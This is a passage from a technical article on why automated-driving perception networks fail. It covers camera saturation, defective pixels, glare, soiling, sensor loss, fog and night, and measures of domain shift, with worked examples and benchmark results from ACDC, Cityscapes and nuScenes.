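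The three levels overlap with each other and with the content layer. A bear in the street is an object-level case, but the extension also lists novelty under the input level, and the bear will probably cause high epistemic uncertainty, which belongs to the model level. It is therefore better to use the method layer alongside the other layers than as an alternative to them. In this example, it would add a second label to the content label "bear" to explain why the network made an error.

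Other classifications divide causes differently. In *3CSim*, Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues (2024) describe one by Pfeil and colleagues based on environmental factors, functional constraints and conditions inside the system. *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving* (2023), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, analyses causes by interpreting the neural network, and relates the network's performance and robustness to the data available during development and validation. It applies its classification to camera images and lidar data. Most of the causes it examines presumably belong to the method layer, which Heidecker and colleagues did not subdivide in 2021.

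### Did the world change, or did the training data miss it?

The extension separates domain-level shifts from deployment-level shifts by their origin. Domain-level shifts arise because the real world has changed between training and use, while deployment-level shifts arise because the training data covered only part of the world from the start. According to the extension, both have the same effect.

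One way to make this precise is to write p_then(x) for the images that a car could have met when the developers collected their data, and p_now(x) for those it meets today. Then

- deployment level: p_train(x) ≠ p_then(x)
- domain level: p_then(x) ≠ p_now(x).

The network's errors depend on the difference between p_train and p_now, which combines domain-level and deployment-level shifts. Which of the two caused an error can't be determined from a single image. Suppose the network performs poorly on an image of a street lit by white lamps. The shift is domain-level if the city replaced its yellow lamps with white ones after the recordings were made, and deployment-level if the white lamps were already there but the developers recorded only by day.

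The examples in the two versions of the scheme don't follow this rule consistently. The 2021 table lists the difference between the EU and the US as a domain shift, but American streets already existed when developers were recording European ones. The extension uses a road suddenly covered by snow to illustrate misspecification, the main cause at the deployment level, even though snowfall is a change in the world. (It also calls the snow a concept shift, although covariate shift would be the more usual term.) "The world has changed" could also mean that the car's surroundings have changed, as when it crosses a border or night falls, but then almost every deployment-level mismatch becomes a domain shift when the car meets it.

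The distinction is still useful when records exist from before and after the release. Suppose a network has an IoU of 0.80 for pedestrians in the developers' tests but only 0.60 in its first month on the road. The tests probably missed some road conditions, and the developers should extend the data and repeat the tests. If the IoU is 0.79 in the first month and falls to 0.60 over two years, something has probably changed since the release, and the developers need regular monitoring and updates. They should inspect the sensors before concluding that the environment has changed, because an ageing lidar or a camera that slowly shifts in its mount could produce the same decline.

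### A missed pedestrian at a tunnel exit

Suppose a car leaves a tunnel into bright sunlight, the camera image turns almost white, and the network misses a pedestrian ahead. In the five-level scheme, this is a global outlier and perhaps also a risky or anomalous scenario. Those labels are enough to choose a monitor, but not to determine why the image was white or whether the network could have found the pedestrian anyway.

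To classify the event by source, an engineer can start with the recorded image. If a human can't find the pedestrian in it either, the engineer should examine the sensor, and recordings from other cars at the same exit will help. If the pedestrian is faint but visible, the engineer should also examine the network and its training data.

| What the engineer finds | Classification by source | Likely remedy |
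|---|---|---|
| Every car's image turns white here and soon recovers | Sensor layer, physical level | A camera that handles a wider range of brightness; more weight on lidar and radar |
| Only this car's image turns white, because the camera's diaphragm sticks | Sensor layer, hardware level | Repair |
| The camera's built-in software fails to balance bright and dark areas | No clear level; a software fault for Possenti and colleagues | Correct the camera software |
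| The pedestrian is visible, but annotators skipped such faint figures in the training images | Method layer, input level | Correct the labels and retrain |
| The training images include many correctly labelled tunnel exits, but this network design still misses faint figures | Method layer, model level | Change the design |
| The car is meant to drive through tunnels, but the training images include none | Method layer, deployment level | Add tunnel images and repeat the tests |

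Several rows may apply at once. Even if every camera's image turns white at the exit, better labels might help the network find pedestrians who are still faintly visible.

The remedy in the top row also depends on how the other sensors perform at that exit. Sunlight doesn't blind radar, but Possenti and colleagues warn that highly reflective surroundings can produce ghost targets by sending the radar signal along several paths. If the tunnel walls do this, the radar may report false obstacles just as the camera stops showing the real one.

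## What do overexposure and defective pixels do to perception?

When overexposure turns a camera image white at a tunnel exit, software can detect a pedestrian only if the sensor recorded some difference between the pedestrian and the background. Whether it did depends on how the sensor measures light. Dead pixels affect perception far less because they leave the rest of the image intact.

### How a sensor saturates

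An image sensor is a grid of millions of light receivers called photosites. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) describes how a camera turns light into an image. Each photosite produces an electrical charge proportional to the number of photons that hit it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. Photosites can't distinguish colours, so a red, green or blue filter covers each one. An image processor then estimates each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, reduces noise and sharpens the picture.

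A photosite can hold only a limited charge. Once it is full, more light in the same exposure no longer changes the reading. Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, model this saturation as

x_sat = min(x, 2^b),

where x is the brightness that an ideal sensor would record and b is the number of bits per pixel. With 8 bits, the limit is 256. Suppose a pedestrian's coat would have a brightness of 300 and the sunlit road behind it 900. The camera records 256 for both, so the outline of the coat disappears. Any other two values above 256 would have given the same image. Software can darken the white area afterwards, but it can only guess what was there.

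Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the faintest light that a sensor can measure in one exposure. If a pixel fills up at 10,000 electrons and electronic noise hides any signal below 5, the ratio is 2,000 to 1. A sunlit road may well be 10,000 times as bright as the darkest parts of a tunnel, in which case this sensor can't capture both in one exposure. A camera inside the tunnel uses a long exposure, which saturates the exit. A short exposure would preserve the road outside but leave the tunnel black.

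Light from a low sun also scatters inside the lens, an effect called flare. *PaniCar* (2025) lists manufacturing imperfections and microscopic scratches from everyday use among the causes. Some of the scattered light forms spots, and some forms a veil that lowers the contrast of the whole image, as *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) shows for two experimental lenses.

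Software can sometimes remove a veil because the veil adds light to what is already there. If the coat has a brightness of 60 and the road 100, a veil of 120 raises them to 180 and 220, and the difference is still 40. A veil of 200 pushes both past the limit, and the difference is lost. *FlareX* (2025) shows images in which a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind flare but found them after software removed the flare. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often removal works.

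A low sun impairs perception more when the road is wet. According to *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), sunlight reflected from a wet surface can hide lane markings completely.

### Defective pixels, dirt and drops

A dead pixel always reads zero, while a hot or stuck pixel may be permanently bright. Other defective pixels only deviate from the correct value. *FixPix* (Sarkar, Ye and colleagues, 2023) notes that defects become more numerous over a sensor's life, but they can still be very rare. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026), a study of a sensor for astronomy, counted 37 defective pixels among about 46 million. The count depends on how far a pixel may deviate before it is considered defective, and there is no standard threshold.

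The harm also depends on the background. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) added defects to images of handwritten digits, which are mostly black. Dead pixels barely affected accuracy, while hot pixels lowered it by roughly 45%. On small colour photographs, hot pixels lowered accuracy by only about 6%. A hot pixel should therefore matter more to a driving system at night than by day.

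Dirt, water and scratches lie in front of the sensor and out of focus, so each affects a soft-edged patch of the image instead of a single pixel. Mud blocks light. A water drop bends light, blurring and displacing whatever is behind the drop. A scratch scatters light, and the scattering is worst when the car faces the sun. According to Ceccarelli and Secci, dirt inside the lens takes longer to remove than dirt on the outer glass and may require a specialist.

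### How the damage reaches the network

Many perception networks begin with convolutional layers. Such a layer moves a small filter across the image, multiplies each pixel under the filter by a weight and adds up the results. With a filter of 3 × 3 pixels, each pixel contributes to nine outputs. If a dead pixel reads 0 instead of 120, those nine outputs change by 120 times the relevant weight, and all the others stay the same. A second layer of this kind spreads the error to 25 positions, but it also mixes the error with correct values. A car that covers thousands of pixels will usually remain recognisable. (An attacker who chooses the pixels can do much more harm, so tolerance of random defects is no protection against attacks.)

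Saturation, by contrast, can erase edges. Suppose a filter that responds to vertical edges has weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Without saturation, its output at the edge between the coat and the road would be 3 × (900 − 300), or 1,800. With saturation, it is 3 × (256 − 256), or 0. Every edge filter gives zero throughout the white area, so the later layers receive no outline of the pedestrian and can use only the surroundings.

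A network's confidence is not a reliable warning of defective pixels. *KS(conf)* (2018) turned a growing share of an image's pixels black or white at random and recorded how confident an image classifier was. Confidence fell until 60% of the pixels were affected. But when all of them were random, the classifier was more confident than on undamaged images and always answered "window screen", so a monitor that checks only for low confidence would miss this failure.

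### Which camera failures matter most?

Ceccarelli and Secci examined how each part of a camera can fail and reproduced many of the failures in software, using 130 settings. They applied the simulated failures to street images from KITTI and ran six object detectors on the results, four that use one camera and two that use a stereo pair.

The score was average precision (AP) for cars. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, recall is the share of real cars the detector finds, and AP averages precision over 40 recall levels. On clean images, the single-camera detectors scored between 86% and 89%. The table shows how many percentage points they lost. The third column averages each detector's loss over the settings and gives the range across the four detectors.

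| Failure | Settings | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels (up to 500, or whole lines) | 6 | At most 4 | 4 |
| Dark stripes across the image | 2 | At most 4 | 4 |
| Dirt | 36 | 1–3 | 12 |
| Scratched or broken lens | 16 | 2–6 | 28 |
| Flare | 1 | 27–32 | 32 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 5 | 15–21 | 67 |
| Uncorrected colour fringes | 4 | 58–77 | 86 |

Scattered dead pixels have little effect on detection. With 500 dead pixels, about 0.1% of a KITTI image, the worst-affected detector lost only 4 points of AP, even though that density is more than a thousand times that of the astronomy sensor. Raindrops reduce AP by widely varying amounts, depending on how much of the image they cover. Ice, condensation and large changes in brightness also reduced AP severely.

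The colour fringes are more surprising because the cars remain visible. The fringes appear when the image processor fails to correct for the lens bending each colour by a different amount. The single-camera detectors also fell below 10% on images without colour, and none of the six detectors exceeded 60% on blurred images in which a human can still make out the vehicles. None of the six had trained on images with altered colours. More varied training might help in these cases, because the evidence is still in the image in an unfamiliar form, but it would not help with a saturated area, where the evidence is missing.

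Ceccarelli and Secci also tested 17 of the settings in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a model that steers from a single front camera. They ran 2,700 drives, including some with clean images, for a total of about 80 hours. The car collided 4 times with clean images, 5 times with one dead pixel and 6 times with dark stripes. A black image, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens gave the worst results. Some drives succeeded even with a black image because the road was straight and empty. Most collisions happened in turns.

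The broken lens did much more harm here than in most of the detection tests. This may be because the simulator used only one scratch pattern, or because finding cars and planning a turn require different parts of the image. The steering model had been trained on images with missing pixels, blur and noise, which may explain why it coped with dead pixels, but strong blur or noise still impaired it.

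Tests on a real car also show that scores on recorded images predict driving performance poorly. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live camera and lidar data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a 450-metre city street. Some camera disturbances that caused only small average errors on recordings made the car leave its lane or collide. One likely reason is that a steering error on the road moves the car and changes the next image, whereas a recording stays the same whatever the model does. An average can also hide a brief, large error. Further training on disturbed images made the steering model more robust to rain, glare and sensor artefacts without harming its normal performance, which supports the case for more varied training.

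### Newer tests of glare and soiling

To measure the effect of saturation alone, Contreras and colleagues multiplied the brightness of 100 KITTI images by a factor between 1.5 and 4 and capped the result at the maximum value. At a factor of 4, any pixel that had more than a quarter of the maximum brightness turns white. They then ran six sizes of the object detector YOLOv10 and computed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The largest version scored 62.3% without saturation, 44.9% at a factor of 1.5 and 27.1% at a factor of 4. A smaller version started at 51.2% and fell only to 41.8%, so the detector that scored best on the original images did not stay the best under saturation. With only 100 images and no clear pattern across the six sizes, it would be unwise to conclude that smaller networks are generally safer.

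Brightening the whole image resembles a wrong exposure more than a low sun. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead adds a round bright spot,

I' = clip(I + 255 α exp(−d² / 2r²), 0, 255),

where I is the original brightness, d is the distance from the centre of the spot, r is between 150 and 300 pixels, and α is between 1.0 and 1.5. With the largest values, even a black pixel turns fully white if it lies within about 270 pixels of the centre. Farther out, the added light fades into a veil. The formula therefore produces both saturation and loss of contrast, but it places the spot at random, often where the sun could not be.

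Adding lidar limits the damage from glare. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) simulated sunlight at five strengths on nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a lidar. In the strongest sunlight, a camera-only detector's mAP (AP averaged over classes) fell from 34.3 to 18.7, while the mAP of BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, fell from 66.9 to 56.3. BEVFusion scored 56.2 with all six cameras switched off, so the cameras contributed almost nothing in the strongest sunlight.

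Researchers have few real images of soiling to work with. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) identifies WoodScape, from the car-parts supplier Valeo, as the first published soiling dataset. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) partly makes up for the shortage with simulated dirt, water blur and scratches, along with soiling patterns taken from WoodScape. It simulates dirt by dividing the image into a 10 × 10 grid, placing random patches in each cell and making them more prominent in bright areas. Developers can vary the patches to simulate light, moderate or heavy soiling and test how much dirt a network tolerates.

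### Lidar and radar counterparts

A lidar with lost beams is roughly comparable to a camera with dead lines of pixels. Each beam scans one line across the surroundings, so a missing beam leaves a gap where a distant pedestrian may go undetected. Lidar has far fewer lines than a camera image, so losing one matters more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, cutting the lidar to four beams lowered BEVFusion's mAP from 66.9 to 41.2. Narrowing the lidar's view to 120 degrees, as a partly blocked window might, lowered mAP to 20.2 even though all the cameras still worked.

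Possenti and colleagues list mud, dirt and ice among the causes of a blocked lidar window. They also describe interference, in which pulses from other lidars create false points, and wet asphalt, which absorbs laser light and leaves gaps in the road surface data. Lidar also has a form of glare, in which light scatters inside the sensor and creates false points. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) presents software that removes these points, but each sensor needs a separate calibration, which dust, condensation or scratches could invalidate. The developers have not yet tested the software in outdoor traffic, where sunlight is stronger.

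Radar has similar problems. Water or dirt on its cover weakens the signal, other radars add structured noise, and failed antenna elements make the measured angles less accurate. Possenti and colleagues found less research on hardware faults in radar than in cameras and lidar, so radar faults are hard to rank by severity.

### Repairing or protecting the image

The standard remedy for saturation is high-dynamic-range imaging, which combines a short exposure for bright areas with longer ones for dark areas. Contreras and colleagues assume three exposures of 33 milliseconds each. With the largest YOLOv10 model, the total time per image rises from 66 to 136 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. Objects also move between exposures. This timing estimate does not apply to sensors that take the long and short exposures at the same time, for example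 with a large and a small photosite in each pixel.

As an alternative, Contreras and colleagues propose a "modulo" sensor, whose pixels start again from zero when they reach the limit. The coat's 300 becomes 44 and the road's 900 becomes 132, so the edge between them remains visible. Software can reconstruct the true values if neighbouring pixels differ by less than half the range, here 128. The coat and the road differ by 600, so the software would find the edge but underestimate the difference. In simulation at a factor of 4, the reconstructed images raised the largest detector's F1 score from 27.1% to 48.1%. They did not test a physical sensor.

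Defective pixels are easier to repair. Manufacturers traditionally map them at the factory and store the map on the chip, and the camera replaces each one's reading with an estimate from its neighbours. The map misses defects that develop later. A common way to find these is to flag any pixel that is the brightest or darkest in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, but this fails when two defects lie close together, because only one of them can be the most extreme.

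Sarkar and colleagues train a network to find defective pixels and average its output over several images, because the defects stay in the same place from one image to the next. With nine images instead of one, the network found about 20% more defects. For clusters of defective pixels, they use a larger network that reconstructs the whole image. In tests on ordinary photographs with artificial defects, it restored images with 70% bad pixels to within about 1.5% of the original values.

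Cleaning has practical limits. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reviews several alternatives to its own compressed-air system. Water-repellent sprays wear off. An ultrasonic system shakes drops off the lens, but it costs more than 100 euros, needs its own power supply and serves only one camera.

If cleaning fails, the car should at least detect the blockage. Ceccarelli and Secci consider an entirely black or white image easy to detect and a broken lens possibly detectable, but the original image is hard to recover in both cases. A warning therefore helps only if the perception software can work without the blocked camera.

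### Losing a whole sensor

A second camera can't serve as a backup if the software needs both cameras to work properly. When Ceccarelli and Secci changed the brightness of only one camera in a stereo pair, the performance of both stereo detectors they tested dropped sharply.

The views of neighbouring cameras on a car usually overlap, so software can partly fill in a missing one. *M²-Occ* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nuScenes by adding a component to SurroundOcc, a network that divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts which are occupied and by what. The component estimates the missing camera's features from the edges of the neighbouring images and from stored typical features of each class.

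| Cameras missing (of six) | IoU without repair | IoU with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7% | 29.8% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 26.2% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 20.2% |

With all six cameras, SurroundOcc scored 31.2%. The repair works best on large surfaces. With the rear camera missing, it raised the IoU for drivable road from 28.1% to 34.2% but lowered the IoU for pedestrians from 8.7% to 6.0%. The IoU for pedestrians did improve when Lin and colleagues added the same repair to a different network. With one camera missing, the repair increased the time per prediction from 0.50 to 0.77 seconds.

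The same detector can give very different results after losing cameras. Two studies tested PETR, a 3D object detector, on cars with both ordinary and fisheye cameras. In *Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026), PETR kept 61% of its normal score after losing both front cameras. In *Distortion-Aware PETR for BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole-Fisheye Cameras* (2026), its mAP after the same loss was only 3.9, while a version adapted to fisheye distortion reached 17.5. A published figure may therefore not hold for another training run or camera arrangement.

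Losing the lidar was even worse for BEVFusion, whose mAP fell to zero although all six cameras were working. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such detectors rely too heavily on lidar during training to work without it. Randomly removing one type of sensor during training raised mAP without lidar to only 12.1 and lowered mAP with all sensors from 66.9 to 56.1.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second path through the network that uses only camera images, trained that path first, and then trained the network to combine the two paths. This version scored 68.3 with all sensors. Without lidar it scored 32.8, about the same as a detector built for cameras alone.

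## How do weather, darkness and a new location change perception?

Fog can make a perception network perform badly even when the camera lens is clear and every pixel works. This is a domain shift because the whole street looks different from the training images. Fog is the easiest example to study because a short formula describes it well enough for researchers to add it to clear images.

### The fog model

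Fog droplets scatter away part of the light that travels from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera from other directions, which adds a whitish glow called airlight. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard model of both effects,

observed = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

Here "scene" is the brightness that the camera would record in clear air, d is the distance to the object in metres, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The coefficient β sets the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is 2.996/β, and call it fog when visibility is below one kilometre.

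Suppose a pedestrian stands 50 metres ahead. The coat has a brightness of 60, the road behind it 100, and the airlight 200.

| β per metre | Visibility | Scene light left after 50 m | Coat | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | – | 100% | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.005 | about 600 m | 78% | 91 | 122 | 31 |
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 61% | 115 | 139 | 24 |
| 0.02 | about 150 m | 37% | 148 | 163 | 15 |

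Unlike a veil of glare in the lens, fog shrinks the difference in brightness between the coat and the road, and the effect grows with distance. In the densest fog of the table, the difference falls to about 5 brightness steps at 100 metres and to less than one at about 185 metres. Software given β and the distance can reverse the formula, but dividing by t multiplies the camera's noise by 2.7 at 50 metres. This may be one reason why removing fog from the images only marginally improved segmentation for Sakaridis and colleagues.

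The model assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that the airlight is equally bright across the image. The second assumption generally holds only by day, because street lamps and headlights illuminate fog unevenly at night.

To apply the formula to Cityscapes, Sakaridis and colleagues needed the distance to every pixel. Software can estimate distance from the offset between the dataset's paired camera images, but the estimates contain errors and large holes. They discarded estimates where the two images disagreed in colour. They then divided each image into about 2,000 patches, fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough reliable estimates, and filled in each remaining patch from one that was similar in colour and position. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has 550 carefully refined images with fine labels and 20,000 more without fine labels. *Semantic Understanding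 of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) finds its fog less realistic than fog added to computer-generated streets, where every distance is known exactly.

Unlike a photograph taken in real fog, each Foggy Cityscapes image has the same street, traffic, camera and labels as a clear original, so any loss of accuracy comes from the fog alone. In *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026), the mIoU of the segmentation network BiSeNetV2 falls from 69.1% on clear images to 54.2% at β = 0.02, and that of DDRNet falls from 77.8% to 56.1%.

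Training can remove most of this loss. Leta and colleagues add a second, smaller branch to such networks. During training, the branch learns to reconstruct the clear image from the foggy one, which forces it to pick out features that fog doesn't destroy. In the car, the network uses those features and skips the reconstruction. With this branch, the loss in dense fog drops to 2.5–2.8 points. This is a best case, because the training images contained fog from the same formula and at the same densities as the test images. Leta and colleagues also found gains on two sets of real foggy images.

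### What rain, snow and night change

Rain weakens contrast too, and it makes surfaces shiny and dark. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICM* that a network can easily confuse a wet sidewalk with a road. Falling snow adds noise to the image, and snow on the ground hides the colours and edges that separate road, sidewalk and grass. At night the camera collects less light, so it must either expose for longer, which blurs moving objects, or amplify the signal, which adds noise. The light also comes from different places than during the day.

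Night changes an image less uniformly than fog, rain or snow. Leta and colleagues measured how similarly each condition alters an image's channels, and found a correlation above 0.8 for fog, rain and snow but about 0.5 for night. Their method relies on that similarity, so they expect it to work less well at night.

Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so darkness hardly affects them. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so if the same β applies to its wavelength, the share of light that survives is exp(−2βd). At 50 metres in the densest fog of the table, that is 14%, compared with 37% for light that crosses once. Raindrops and snowflakes can also reflect the pulse and appear as points in empty air. A bank of ploughed snow changes the measured shape of the street.

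Car radar uses wavelengths of about four millimetres, far larger than a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens the signal. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and weaken it more. In a system that combines a camera, lidar and radar, dense fog is therefore a large shift for the camera and lidar but a small one for the radar. Night is a large shift only for the camera.

### What a new country changes

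The five-level scheme treats a new location as a domain shift, but a move to another country usually changes more than appearance.

In a new location, buildings, vegetation and road surfaces look different, which is covariate shift. Moving to a country with many motorcycles and few cars also causes label shift. An auto-rickshaw belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so it is a semantic shift, and a road sign with an unknown design may be one as well. Some markings also change meaning between countries, which is concept shift. In the United States, a yellow line separates opposing traffic, whereas in Germany yellow lines mark temporary lanes at roadworks and override the white ones. A model that has learned the German rule would therefore misinterpret a yellow line in the United States.

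Driving on the other side of the road affects motion prediction more than segmentation, because the usual paths through every junction are mirrored. A segmentation network can still recognise a car that approaches on the right, though its training images may mostly show the backs of cars there.

Published scores capture only part of the effect of a new location. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on Cityscapes and tested it on two other collections of street images. The network reached an mIoU of 67.6% on BDD100K, which comes from the United States, and 78.5% on Mapillary, which comes from around the world. A 2018 method in the same comparison scored 48.6% and 57.0%. But the tests use only the 19 classes that the datasets share, so they don't measure how a network handles other objects,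 such as a rickshaw. The datasets also differ in camera, weather and time of day, and some of the labels for BDD100K's bad-weather images are wrong, so the 67.6% doesn't isolate the effect of moving from Europe to the United States.

### Accuracy in real bad weather

The main test for real weather is *ACDC*, a set of 4,006 images from Switzerland with about 1,000 each for fog, night, rain and snow. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded each condition separately and kept only the stretches where it was intense. They then drove the same routes in clear daylight and matched the images by GPS position. Annotators first labelled whatever they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to label more. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, about twice as long as for Cityscapes. ACDC uses the same classes as Cityscapes, so a network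 trained on Cityscapes can run on it unchanged.

In 2021, five networks trained on Cityscapes had mIoUs between 33% and 44% on ACDC, and all did worst at night. HRNet, which scored 80.4% on Cityscapes, fell to 35.3% on ACDC. Training on ACDC's own labels raised it to 75.0%, so most of the information was still in the images. When HRNet trained on both datasets together, it scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so adding bad-weather images did not reduce its accuracy in good weather. Some of the original drop presumably came from the different camera and country, but the researchers did not measure this by testing the Cityscapes networks on clear Swiss images.

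Much has changed since then, mainly because of large vision models trained on enormous collections of images. The network by Bai and colleagues combines two of these models, CLIP (trained to match images with text) and DINOv2 (trained on images without labels). Both stay fixed while the parts that connect them learn segmentation from Cityscapes. *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025) also combines two such models, in a network called MFuser. The table gives the mIoU in percent for each condition.

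| Network | Labelled training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, 2021 | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet, 2021 | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| MFuser, 2025 | Cityscapes | 82.3 | 57.9 | 78.6 | 74.9 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2026 | Cityscapes | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

MFuser's four scores average 73.5%, the same as the HRNet trained on ACDC, even though MFuser learned segmentation only from clear daytime images. MFuser does better than the HRNet in fog and worse at night. The 2026 network averages slightly less, 72.8%, because it is weaker in rain. *FisherTune* (2025) lists a higher average, 77.5%, but this figure may not be comparable because some papers test on ACDC's validation images and others on its test images.

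*Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, also attributes much of the recent progress to large pretrained models. One likely reason is that their training images include foggy and snowy streets. If so, the model has already seen similar streets, and only its labeled images are limited to clear weather. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* accordingly no longer counts weather as a corner case once the training data include it. Li and colleagues caution that the pretraining collections still contain far fewer images of bad weather than of good weather.

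Averages also conceal which objects a network misses. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of another network, DeepLabv3+, for each condition and compared the classes. Sidewalks were hardest in snow, with an IoU of 70.9% against 75.9% or more elsewhere, probably because snow makes them look like the road. Traffic signs fell to 54.4% at night, from at least 71.7% in the other conditions. People were hardest to find in fog, at 53.5%, compared with 67.4% at night and 78.2% in snow. This fits the fog model, since distant pedestrians are small and lose most of their contrast. (The four sets show different streets, so small differences between conditions may have other causes.)

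ACDC doesn't contain combinations such as rain at night. *BTSeg* (2023) describes a later benchmark, ACG, which has 922 images from four existing datasets. Some of these images show several adverse conditions at once.

### Which of these shifts can training close?

Developers who have images from the new conditions but no labels for them can use unsupervised domain adaptation. A common version uses two copies of a network, a teacher and a student. The teacher predicts labels for the new images, and the student trains on those predictions along with the correct labels from Cityscapes. During training, the teacher's weights gradually move toward the student's.

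Early attempts to adapt networks to real weather mostly failed. Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight methods on a network that scored 38.0% on ACDC without adaptation. Six lowered its score, and the best raised it to 45.7%. Training on just 100 labelled ACDC images gave 47.1%.

By August 2026, *Ultra* (2026) had reached 73.0%, and a month later Li and colleagues reached 75.7%, slightly more than HRNet had achieved with all of ACDC's training labels. Their method replaces parts of an image where the teacher's predictions are uncertain, such as a patch of snowy sidewalk, with pixels from a part of the same class where its predictions are confident. The network is trained to produce the same output for both versions. This added 1.3 to 2.0 points. Most of their 5.3-point lead over a well-known method from 2023 comes from using a newer pretrained model, DINOv3.

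Much of the drop in performance can also remain after adaptation. A network in *FRIEREN* (2025) scored 81.9% on Cityscapes and 61.9% on ACDC. Adaptation without labels raised the ACDC score to 66.1%, recovering about a fifth of the 20-point drop.

Night is the hardest condition to handle. Even when trained with ACDC's labels, HRNet scored nine points lower at night than in fog, and at least eleven points lower than in rain or snow. Li and colleagues found that their gains came mostly from fog and snow, and they suspect that their method helps less in very dark scenes, where sky and trees look alike.

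Part of the reason is that some of the evidence is missing from the image. ACDC marks the regions that annotators could label only with the help of the clear image or the video. Sakaridis and colleagues used a score that rewards a network for low confidence in those regions and high confidence elsewhere. If DeepLabv3+'s confidence had matched the marked regions exactly, its score would have risen by 7.9 points at night but only 1.5 in snow. Its actual confidence values gave it a lower score than full confidence everywhere would have. More training may improve the network's guesses about a black corner of the image, but a car should use another sensor or headlights to detect what is there.

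Training on night images carries over to other conditions. DeepLabv3+ scored 58.5% in fog when trained on night images, but 40.7% at night when trained on fog. Fog and snow showed almost no such asymmetry, since a model trained on either one scored about 59% on the other. A developer with a small budget for labels might therefore begin with night images.

### Measuring the size of a shift

A drop in accuracy shows how much a shift harms one network, but measuring it requires labels. Developers also want to know how far two sets of recordings differ before labelling them, and there are two common ways to measure this.

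The Wasserstein distance is the average distance by which one set of values would have to move to become the other. For a single feature and two samples of equal size n, the calculation is simple. Sort both samples and compare them in order,

W = (1/n) Σ |x_(i) − y_(i)|.

Suppose three daytime images have average brightnesses of 90, 110 and 130, and three night images have 20, 30 and 40. Pairing them in order gives differences of 70, 80 and 90, so the distance between the two sets is the average, 80. A network represents each image with hundreds of features instead of one, so software has to find the pairing with the smallest total distance.

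The alternative is to train a classifier to tell which set a recording comes from. If the sets are alike, its accuracy on new recordings will be about 50%, no better than guessing. For an accuracy a, the quantity 2(a − ½) runs from 0 to 1. For the best possible classifier, it equals the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A real classifier may not detect every difference, so its result is a lower bound on this distance.

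The two measures can give different results, and neither is a test of whether a change matters for driving. For example, if a software update made one corner pixel of every image slightly brighter, a classifier could learn to separate old images from new ones perfectly, but the Wasserstein distance between the two sets would be tiny.

In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the classifier method to road tests by the Chinese company Didi. They wanted to compare software versions fairly, since a new version may look better only because it was tested in easier traffic. They used about 177,000 segments of 10 to 15 seconds in which another vehicle cuts in. A network compresses each segment into 64 numbers that describe the road and the positions, speeds and sizes of the vehicles. The network uses no camera images, so the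 study measures changes in traffic rather than in appearance.

With the software version held fixed, the classifier distinguished two weeks in the same region with 53.4% accuracy and two regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy, corresponding to distances of about 0.07 and 0.33. Accuracy varied with the type of classifier, but the difference was larger between regions than between weeks for all six types. This supports the view that a new location changes how traffic behaves as well as how the street looks.

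Lu and colleagues also looked for differences between two weeks by finding groups of similar segments in which one week was over-represented. They found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in and a temporary construction site.

Even so, the shift between weeks had little effect on the company's measure of uncomfortable driving. Such events occurred in 6.24% of segments in one week and 6.08% in the other, a difference of 0.16 percentage points, whereas a distance of 0.07 means that some other events must have differed in frequency by about seven points. In a separate test on all kinds of traffic, the rate of uncomfortable driving rose from 1.10% on one day to 1.18% two days later. This change is small in absolute terms, but a developer who used the first day's rate to predict the third day's would be off by 6.5%. Giving more weight to the kinds of segment that were more common on the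 third day cut this error to about 1%.

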